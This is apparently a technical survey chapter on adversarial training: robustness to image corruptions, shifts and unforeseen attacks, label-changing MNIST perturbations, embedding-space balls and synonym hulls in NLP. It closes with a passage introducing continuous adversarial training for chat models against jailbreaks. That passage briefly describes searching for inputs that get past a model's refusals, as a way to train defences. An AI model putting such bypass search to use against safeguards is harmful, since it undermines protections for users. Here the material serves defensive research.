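Noise is the easiest case for the flat-boundary argument. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a wider range of changes in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021). They used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

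A ResNet-18 with standard training classified 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training in L2 balls of radius 0.1 raised this to 83.4% and lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 95.1% to 93.6%. The corruptions typically had an L2 norm about ten times that radius.

A wider ball would have lowered accuracy on corrupted images. With L∞ balls, that accuracy was 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 but 73.8% at 8/255, the usual radius for this dataset. Kireev and colleagues explain that a wide ball lowers accuracy on unmodified images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. They tuned the radius on the corruptions they used for testing, but tuning it on separate ones led to the same results.

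Their finding explains part of a disagreement in earlier work. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, a 2020 paper, reported that L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. Kireev and colleagues point out that such comparisons used publicly available models without adjusting the radius. The radius doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Ford and colleagues also used a publicly available model, and it scored 80.9% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary model.

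On ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the benefit nearly disappeared. Even with the best radius, L2 training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Training on random noise takes less compute than adversarial training and covers much larger perturbations, but Kireev and colleagues found that it can tune a model to a single noise level. Gaussian noise of a fixed σ lies almost entirely near the surface of a sphere, so training on it lowers the average loss there but doesn't guarantee a lower loss inside. A model trained only on images with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and did worse on cleaner images. It scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Leaving half of the training images clean and doubling σ for the others raised the score to 85.0%. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because it searches the whole ball.

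The comparison slightly favors noise training because CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise. AugMix offers a fairer comparison, since it trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations and leaves out those in the benchmark. With an added penalty for inconsistent predictions, it reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, well above adversarial training on both.

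The shortage of training examples also limits noise training. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Why fog behaves differently from noise

Average scores conceal large losses on some corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, for some of the corruptions:

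| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur by 9 to 23 points in these rows but reduced it by 17 points in fog. The losses grow with the severity of the corruption. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with the most severe contrast corruption, and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the densest fog.

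Which model does better overall depends on how the results are averaged. The usual summary score for this benchmark divides a model's error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error and averages the ratios, so extra mistakes count more on easy corruptions, where the ordinary model makes few. The adversarially trained model was 8% worse than the ordinary one by this measure, although its average accuracy was higher.

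Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Noise contains far more high-frequency content than natural images do. Blur removes high-frequency content, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies. If training makes a model ignore high frequencies, the model becomes more stable under noise and blur but depends more on the low frequencies that fog alters.

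In one experiment, researchers added random noise of L2 length 8, restricted to selected frequencies, to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, an ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as an adversarially trained model and a model trained with noise. When it contained only high frequencies, those two models did far better than the ordinary one.

High frequencies contain information that a classifier can use. An ImageNet model trained and tested on images filtered to keep almost nothing but high frequencies exceeded 50% accuracy, although people could barely see anything in them. A model that learns to ignore these patterns loses some information that helps on ordinary test images, which is consistent with the lower accuracy on unmodified images in the table.

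The frequency explanation has a gap, however. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency alone mattered, this training should have improved the model's accuracy in fog. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in the low ones.

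Random noise spreads its length over all directions, so little of it points towards the boundary. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together, and a large part of its length may point in a direction that affects the model's output. In that case, moving the boundary outward by a few tenths helps much less. Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy in fog and under reduced contrast fell even when they trained with a small, carefully chosen radius.

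AutoAugment, which trains models on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. The test corruptions are artificial, however, and in Taori and colleagues' collection, robustness to them was only weakly related to effective robustness on new photographs.

### Small rotations and shifts

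Fog leaves every object in its place, but a shift moves the whole image, and even a tiny shift can produce a large L2 distance. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels whose left half is black and right half white. Moving it one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 white pixels black. With three color channels per pixel, this changes 672 values by 1 each, for a distance of √672, or about 25.9. Real photographs have softer edges, which reduces the distance, but they also have many more edges, which increases it.

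Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their width and height, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under one random change and under the worst of 775 combinations on a grid. The adversarially trained model in the table used L∞ balls, and no L2-trained model took part. All figures are percentages:

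| Training | Unmodified | Random change | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (L∞) | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

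A random change lowered the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 22 points and the ordinary model's by 32, but the adversarially trained model was still less accurate after the change. Under the worst change on the grid, both models had very low accuracy. On MNIST, L∞ training clearly reduced worst-case accuracy, from 26.0% for the ordinary model to 1.2% for the adversarially trained one.

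Training on rotated and shifted images worked much better. In "worst of ten" training, the program tries ten random changes to each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This keeps the min-max idea of adversarial training but replaces the ball with a set described by three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unmodified images. Training on random changes without selecting the worst one raised worst-case accuracy by less than two points.

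The usual gradient search works poorly for rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues ran it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell only to 62.7%. Trying ten random combinations of angle and position lowered it to 20.1%, and searching the full grid of combinations lowered it to 2.8%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary, so a search that only climbs soon gets stuck on one. A grid search is practical here because only three numbers vary, but it would be impractical over all the values of an image with 150,528 of them.

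### Attacks absent from training

Nobody can list in advance every change a model will meet. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces attacks for use only in testing. The main test in the paper's second version has eight attacks, each of which makes one kind of change. An attack may warp the image, place snowflakes over it, perturb its JPEG encoding, cover it with a striped noise pattern, or imitate wood grain, coloured polygons, pixelation or a glitching screen.

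Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that turns an image x and a set of parameters δ into an altered image. The parameters might set the brightness of each snowflake. Projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging δ within a norm ball, which is in parameter space rather than pixel space. The researchers also ran a study with people to check that the content of the altered images was still recognisable.

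An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy over the eight attacks. Training in L2 balls raised the average to 6.4% at radius 1, 12.2% at radius 3 and 13.9% at radius 5. L∞ training at 8/255 raised it to 10.0%. L2 training therefore improved accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, but from a very low starting point, and it reduced accuracy on unmodified images, as adversarial training usually does.

The gain at radius 5 varied widely by attack. Accuracy rose from zero to 39.7% under the JPEG attack, which adds a bounded perturbation to an encoded form of the image and so most resembles an attack in pixel space. It rose to 15.4% under snow and 11.9% under warping, but only to 0.3% under the coloured polygons. Without the JPEG attack, the average would be about 10%.

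Some models did well without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a large set of unlabelled images, averaged 27.7%. A large ConvNeXt-V2 network averaged 19.2%, although a standard L∞ attack with a radius of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, so a model can resist some unfamiliar attacks without resisting those inside a pixel ball. These results do not show that adversarial training is unnecessary, because both networks are much bigger than a ResNet-50. A ConvNeXt of moderate size trained in L∞ balls scored 22.3%, more than the larger ConvNeXt-V2.

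In the earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained models on ImageNet-100 at increasing L∞ radii and tested them against L∞ attacks and six unfamiliar ones. A score of 100 means that a model did as well as models trained against the attack being tested. As the radius grew from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average score against the six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who tested only L∞ attacks would have concluded that training at the largest radius made the model much more robust.

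### Digits that change inside the ball

All the changes so far leave the correct label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small perturbations that change it and tested whether robust models' predictions change too. They used MNIST, the only image dataset on which researchers could then train models to withstand large perturbations.

Their program alters digits without using the model under test. It starts from a digit, say an 8, and compares it with images of other digits, which it rotates and shifts slightly because this does not affect what they show. It picks the image nearest to the 8, perhaps a 3, and changes the 8 towards it. One version limits how many pixels can change. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters and tries copying only some of the clusters, because erasing two strokes can be enough to turn an 8 into a 3. The other version lets every pixel change by at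 most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unmodified digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. When the program altered only a few pixels, about 26 on average, 55 of 100 digits changed class. With the L∞ budget, 21 of 100 changed class at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 budget, and 88% of those changed class. The program's figures therefore understate how often the ball contains a digit of another class.

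Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the digits to which people had given a new label. The table shows how often each model agreed with the people:

| Alteration | Ordinary model | L∞-trained, radius 0.3 | L2-trained, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞ budget of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞ budget of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

All three models classified 99% of unmodified digits correctly. The percentages for altered digits come from small samples, but they differ in the same direction in every row. The L∞-trained model never classified an altered image as the new digit when the change stayed within its training radius, where training had rewarded keeping the original label.

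The result for the L2-trained model is more surprising, because changing 26 pixels from black to white moves an image by about 5.1, well outside a ball of radius 2, yet this model missed most of the changes. Tramèr and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the L∞ radius. A model trained at 0.2 had little protection against ordinary attacks at larger radii, but at 0.3 and above it missed more real changes to the digit than an ordinary model did. Adversarial training can thus make a model insensitive to changes outside the ball, which helps with random noise but is harmful when the change turns one digit into another.

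A mathematical certificate does not help here, because it assumes that the original label still applies after the digit is altered. One tested model came with a valid proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this budget, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-altered digits.

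### Why ordinary test scores miss the problem

These models did not do badly on ordinary digits, even though they overlooked a change from 8 to 3. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so some features predict the label much better there than in handwriting in general. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps a good deal in predicting whether an MNIST image shows an 8.

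An artificial task shows how training against perturbations can teach a model the wrong feature. The sign of one feature, x₁, determines the right answer, and its value is either −½ or +½. Another feature, x₂, is either −1 or +1. Its sign almost always matches the answer in the cleaned dataset but is nearly unrelated to it elsewhere. A perturbation of size 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂, so training at that radius pushes the model towards x₂. The model then scores well on the dataset, even under attack, but gives wrong answers when the two features disagree.

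This resembles Moayeri and colleagues' argument about backgrounds, except that here a wide ball makes the model abandon the core feature altogether.

If the trainer knows that x₂ is irrelevant, randomising it during training keeps the model from relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits before adding adversarial perturbations. The resulting models agreed with people more often than other adversarially trained models did, but at large radii they still agreed less often than an ordinary model.

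It is less clear whether this matters for photographs at the usual radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that L∞ perturbations of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10 and that 32/255 is enough to blend one class into another, but these are three to four times the usual 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) added a human evaluation of CIFAR-10 images, which helps show how high a model's score under attack can sensibly go. If people can no longer recognise the original class in some attacked images, a model that still gives the original label on all of them is reproducing the dataset's labels rather than identifying what the images show.

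### What no single radius can do

On photographs, a harmless change can be larger than one that replaces the object. The one-pixel shift of the black and white image has length 25.9, while Tramèr and colleagues' replacement of a goldfinch with a pineapple has length 19 (assuming pixel values between 0 and 1). A radius large enough to include the shift would also include the replacement. The same problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because hiding a small object changes few pixels.

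Even among harmless changes, the best radius depends on the test. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found that L∞ training worked best on common corruptions at a radius of about 1/255, and that 8/255 was worse than no adversarial training. Against Kaufmann and colleagues' unfamiliar attacks on the same dataset, models trained at 8/255 averaged 41.4% and those trained at 4/255 averaged 37.3%. The two groups used different training methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference still makes sense. A corruption is a fixed or random change, so a slightly more distant boundary may be enough. An attack searches for the worst case, so a larger margin helps even if it lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat.

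### Training against several perturbation types

An obvious response is to train on more than one kind of perturbation. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image with both an L∞ and an L2 perturbation and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. This took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best average score on unfamiliar attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Ordinary training scored 14.0, so L2 training alone provided nearly all of the benefit. Models trained against both L∞ perturbations and warping never resisted warping as well as models trained against moderate warping alone.

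A later method trains a network with a noise generator, which learns what perturbations to add so that the network resists several norms at once. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. It averaged 51.1% on unfamiliar attacks, which they compare with 21.4% for the best model trained on a single norm. Elsewhere in the paper, however, networks of the same architecture trained on a single norm reach 41.5% and 45.8%, so the method's true advantage may be closer to five points than thirty.

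Combining adversarial training with varied images gave a clearer gain. PixMix, which blends training photographs with other pictures such as fractals, scored 15.0% on these attacks when used alone. L∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%. The combination also classified 91.4% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 89.3% for L∞ training alone.

A model trained on several types of change separately has not necessarily been trained on images that combine them. Engstrom and colleagues added L∞ perturbations to rotated and shifted images and found that the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

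Another approach is to train within a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network. This distance often matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. On a 100-class version of Kaufmann and colleagues' test, training this way scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised the score to 29.5%.

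The search takes a lot of computation because there is no simple formula for projecting an image back into a perceptual ball. Kireev and colleagues avoided the projection by perturbing the hidden layers directly, within an L2 ball at each chosen layer, though a perturbed hidden layer need not correspond to any image. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method. Accuracy on corrupted images was 84.1%, slightly above the 83.4% from L2 balls in pixel space, and adding the method to AugMix raised AugMix's accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5%.

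## Synonyms and tokens: what a ball around a word vector contains

BERT-tiny, a small language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, each with a vector of 128 numbers. A ball around one of these vectors contains infinitely many points, but perhaps only the centre corresponds to anything a user could type.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they should represent the "embedding gap". In their experiments on proving classifiers robust, small balls were the easiest to verify but contained very few sentences, so the proofs had little practical value. Larger balls contained more sentences but were harder to verify.

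### Training inside the convex hull of a word's synonyms

If a classifier should give the same answer when someone replaces a word with a synonym, the allowed set should contain the synonyms' vectors and little else. Dong, Ji and colleagues built such a set in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021).

The synonyms came from an existing list. Its makers took each word's eight nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard collection of word vectors, after the vectors had been adjusted so that near neighbours would be synonyms. Without this adjustment, words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can be close together because they occur in similar contexts. A ball wide enough to contain a word's synonyms may therefore contain its antonyms too.

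A film review in the IMDB dataset allows about 6¹⁰⁸ combinations of synonyms on average, or roughly 10⁸⁴, far too many to train on one by one. Dong and colleagues instead searched the convex hull of each word's synonyms, which is the smallest convex region that contains all their vectors. For two words it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. Any point in the hull of T words is a weighted average of their vectors:

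v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1

The search for the worst point works as follows:

1. Give each synonym an unrestricted number ŵⱼ and convert these numbers into weights with wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵₖ). The weights are then always positive and sum to 1, so no projection is necessary.
2. Mix the synonyms' vectors with these weights at every position in the text, and measure how far the model's prediction moves from its prediction for the original text.
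3. Adjust the numbers ŵⱼ to increase that difference, while penalising the entropy −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight, so the penalty pushes the mixture towards an actual word.
4. After ten rounds, update the model and the word vectors on the points reached.

The table compares this method with several others on IMDB, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The two networks are an LSTM, which processes words in order, and a convolutional network (CNN). The genetic attack evolves a population of altered reviews, while PWWS replaces words greedily, guided by their influence on the prediction. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

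| Training | LSTM, unmodified | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, unmodified | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Synonyms chosen by gradient | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Convex hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

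The L2 ball did by far the worst of the four defences, although Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the result for the best one. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ball training raised a simple network's accuracy under the genetic attack only from 28.8% to 35.0%. The hull raised it to 76.3% and the box to 75.0%.

The shape of the set may not explain the whole difference. A point in the hull is a mixture of the synonyms' vectors, so training on it changes all of those vectors together. Training on a perturbation in a ball does not do this, and the ball and box methods worked best with the GloVe vectors frozen. Much of the hull method's robustness was in the vectors. When Dong and colleagues moved the hull-trained vectors into a new LSTM and trained it in the ordinary way, it scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9%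 for one with GloVe vectors.

The entropy penalty provides cleaner evidence that it matters whether training points are near real words. Adding it raised the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, although the hull stayed the same.

The attacks drew their replacements from the same synonym list as the training, so the results show robustness only to swaps on that list. The hull-trained LSTM lost six points of accuracy on unmodified reviews. BERT, a pre-trained transformer, lost 14.7 points on them, falling from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

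Zhou, Zheng and colleagues had already trained on mixtures of synonyms in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). Their method draws the mixture weights at random, moves the resulting points towards higher loss and trains on every point along the way. At test time it averages the model's predictions over several random mixtures. They also added synonyms of synonyms to the training hull, with smaller weights, because an attacker's replacement word has its own synonym list. Dong and colleagues object that the search can drift away from real words, which their own entropy penalty discourages throughout.

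### How little of the ball the hull fills

To compare the shapes, Dong and colleagues projected GloVe vectors onto two dimensions and drew the smallest circle and the smallest upright rectangle around each set of synonyms. On average, the hull covered 8.4% of the circle's area and 29.2% of the rectangle's.

The difference is much greater in the full space, because a word and its eight synonyms span at most eight dimensions, while word vectors usually have several hundred. The hull therefore has no volume in that space, just as a flat triangle has no volume in a room. Nearly every direction from the centre of the ball leads away from all the synonyms.

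### When a ball reaches another token

The circle in that comparison was wide enough to contain every synonym. A training ball has a radius that someone chose, and it may not reach any other token at all. Suppose two token embeddings both have length n, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The squared distance between them is n² + n² − 2n²c, so the distance is

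n √(2 − 2c)

If two token vectors have length n and cosine similarity c, a ball of radius 0.1n around one reaches the other only if 2 − 2c ≤ 0.01, which requires c ≥ 0.995. Letting the second vector have a different length barely changes this threshold. The distance between them is still at least n √(1 − c²) when c is positive, so c must be at least about 0.995.

Tokens in current language models are nowhere near this close. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, sampled 4,096 tokens from each of eight models and found the highest cosine between each one and any other token in the vocabulary. The table gives the results for four of the models, with the distances that follow if the vectors have equal length:

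| Model | Median highest cosine | Distance | 99th percentile | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 1.26n | 0.51 | 0.99n |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.34 | 1.15n | 0.60 | 0.90n |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | 1.17n | 0.68 | 0.80n |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.48 | 1.02n | 0.81 | 0.62n |

Moonlight had the closest neighbours of the eight, but even in Moonlight, 99% of the sampled tokens had no neighbour of any length within 0.59n. A ball of radius 0.1n around such a token contains no other token, and every point in it is closer to the original token than to any other.

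Random noise has to be far longer than a perturbation in a chosen direction to change which token is nearest. Jia and colleagues added noise to the Nemotron embeddings, which have 4,096 dimensions, and ranked tokens by their angle to the result. When the noise was about 14 times as long as the embedding, the original token still ranked first in half of the cases. An attacker who moves straight toward the nearest neighbour passes the halfway point after 0.58n for the median token. Ford and colleagues described the same contrast between random and chosen directions for images.

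In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between token vectors across BERT-tiny's whole vocabulary, using the maximum norm (L∞). The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.106. The L2 distance between two vectors is never shorter than the L∞ distance, so an L2 ball centred on a token with a radius below 0.030 also contains no other token. They certified the model at radii of 0.001 to 0.002, or 3% to 7% of the distance between the closest pair, and state that balls of this size represent continuous perturbations, not word swaps.

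However, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that versions of a token with and without a leading space, such as "hi" and " hi", are often a small L2 distance apart, as are some punctuation marks and special tokens. Jia and colleagues could have missed such pairs, because they left out special tokens and a 99th percentile does not describe the closest 1%. Still, pairs that would fit into a ball of radius 0.1n must be rare in the models they measured. In Qwen3-8B, the sampled tokens had an average of 0.0002 neighbours with a cosine above 0.7, or about one such neighbour in the whole sample.

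### Why a wider ball does not solve the problem

Widening the ball until it includes a few synonyms would be difficult, because the number of tokens inside can rise steeply with the radius. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, counted the tokens within increasing distances of selected tokens. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, an older language model, the number grew roughly as the 53rd power of the radius. Where that rule holds, a ball 5% wider contains about 13 times as many tokens.

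The growth also differs from token to token. Around "$" the growth rate changed at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, and around "¢" it changed once, at about 3.9. Robinson and colleagues found many statistically significant irregularities of this kind in four models. So a single radius is unlikely to include a similar range of alternatives for every token.

A ball that includes other words can also stop a model from distinguishing them. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) perturbs the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next words. If the vectors of two words are within ε of each other, neither word can reliably score higher than the other, because the worst perturbation always penalises the higher-scoring one. In this setting, training therefore pushes the vectors more than ε apart, which tends to leave no other words in the ball.

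### A ball compares texts position by position

So far each ball has surrounded a single token. For a text of L tokens, the trainer places the embeddings one after another in a long list, and a perturbation δ consists of one vector δᵢ for each position. Its L2 norm is

‖δ‖₂ = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²)

This measure compares tokens position by position, so a ball of any radius excludes paraphrases with a different number of tokens.

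Even if both texts were padded to the same length, the distance between them would be a poor guide to meaning. Adding "Please" to the front of a 20-token request moves every original token one place to the right, so nearly every position now holds a different token. Most pairs of token vectors in Jia and colleagues' models are almost at right angles, which puts them about 1.4n apart if they have equal length. Across 20 positions, this gives a total L2 distance of about 6.3n. Replacing one word with its antonym changes a single position, usually by no more than 1.4n. The polite version is thus more than four times as far from the original as a request with the opposite meaning. Similarly, shifting a photograph by one pixel can produce a larger L2 distance than replacing the object in it.

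Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, allows every token embedding to move by up to a fixed amount in the maximum norm, and describes this as a model of synonym substitutions and paraphrases. However, the definition compares embeddings at the same position, so it can cover only paraphrases that keep the number of tokens. It also lets all the embeddings move at once, whereas a synonym swap changes one embedding by a large amount and leaves the others unchanged. A small ball therefore excludes the swap but includes many combinations of small changes that no rewording produces.

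Convex hulls have the same limitation. Dong and colleagues build one for each word position, so "film" can become "movie" but not "motion picture", and the word order can't change.

Counting edits instead of measuring distances between vectors does not help much. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrasing can substitute many tokens and require many edits without changing the meaning. It therefore adds a distance based on the cosine between sentence vectors, each of which is the average of the sentence's token embeddings. Averaging allows texts of different lengths to be compared, but if the embeddings are the model's input vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

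Casadio and colleagues also represented each sentence by a single vector, using a separate network trained for that purpose. They collected rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the rewordings' vectors, rotating it to fit closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen rewordings, partly because of their size and partly their shape. Training on the worst points inside the boxes generally worked better than training on those inside balls.

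The method depends on the quality of the rewordings. In one of their examples, a language model reworded a question about whether the chatbot is human as a question about whether it enjoys conversation. A classifier proven to give the same label across the whole region would then treat both as asking whether the chatbot is human.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that testing within a ball can miss differences in stability that appear across paraphrases. They examined two attention heads in BERT-tiny, which control how much each token draws on the others, and tested whether each head kept giving the most weight to the same token. In balls of radius 0.002, the two heads were equally stable. In regions spanned by five paraphrases, the researchers could certify stability in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. These percentages are rough because they come from only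 three sets of paraphrases.

### How a ball without other tokens can still help

A ball can be useful even if it contains no text except its centre. For a small radius, the worst loss inside it is approximately

L(x) + ε ‖∇L(x)‖₂

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Training inside the ball therefore penalises steep changes in the loss around the text. If the model's response becomes smoother over a wider region than the ball, it may also change less on the way to a neighbouring token. Training on images had such an effect when small balls improved accuracy under much larger random noise.

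The guarantees that smoothness provides are weak at the distances between tokens. Chen and colleagues studied what happens to a model's behaviour under small random changes to its weights, and translated the result into an approximate bound for token swaps. Let p be the model's average safety score when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs the weights. After swaps whose embedding changes have a combined L2 length D, the score should be at least

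Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For Qwen2.5-7B they found p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With p = 0.9, the bound falls to one half once D reaches about 0.0038, so it is useful only for tokens with almost identical vectors. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and exclude changes that alter the number of tokens, such as random capitalisation that makes the tokeniser split words differently.

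A model can do better than its guarantee, and Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, tested this on real texts. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews from IMDB or from MR, a set of shorter reviews, and then also tested it on Yelp reviews, a natural distribution shift. Their L2 limit of 0.003 is a tenth of the smallest token distance in BERT-tiny, although they used a different BERT model. The first four columns give accuracy in per cent. The last two give the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks, for which lower is better:

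| Training | IMDB | IMDB model on Yelp | MR | MR model on Yelp | Attacks, IMDB | Attacks, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| L2 ball | 93.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Adversarial word swaps (A2T) | 92.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| Translation and back | 93.4 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 41.6 | 56.5 |

Adversarial training within the L2 ball improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points on new reviews, both from the source of the training data and from Yelp. This supports the smoothing argument, but the gains are small and depend on the method. A variant that penalised differences between the predictions for original and perturbed texts reduced the MR model's accuracy on Yelp from 87.1% to 81.8%.

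Ball training did little against word swaps on average, and the effect varied widely by attack. On IMDB, the success rate of the A2T attack fell from 59.5% to 43.0%, but that of TextFooler, which also replaces words one at a time, rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. Unlike ball training, training on adversarial word swaps made models more resistant to attacks and less accurate on ordinary reviews. Translating reviews into another language and back, which produced whole new sentences, reduced the attacks' success on IMDB the most and left accuracy almost unchanged.

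## Continuous adversarial training of chat models (CAT)

Developers want a chat model to refuse harmful requests however users word them, and must teach this from a limited set of examples. One way is to search for text that gets past the model's refusals and train on it. R2D2, the first method to do this successfully for chat models, is slow because tokens cannot change gradually and each search takes thousands of model evaluations. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed the token embeddings instead and tested whether robustness to these perturbations carries over to text.

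### A separate ball around each token

Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a request, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε at every position. Each token therefore has its own L2 ball. If every δᵢ has length ε, the combined perturbation for n tokens has length ε√n, or about 4.5ε for 20 tokens.

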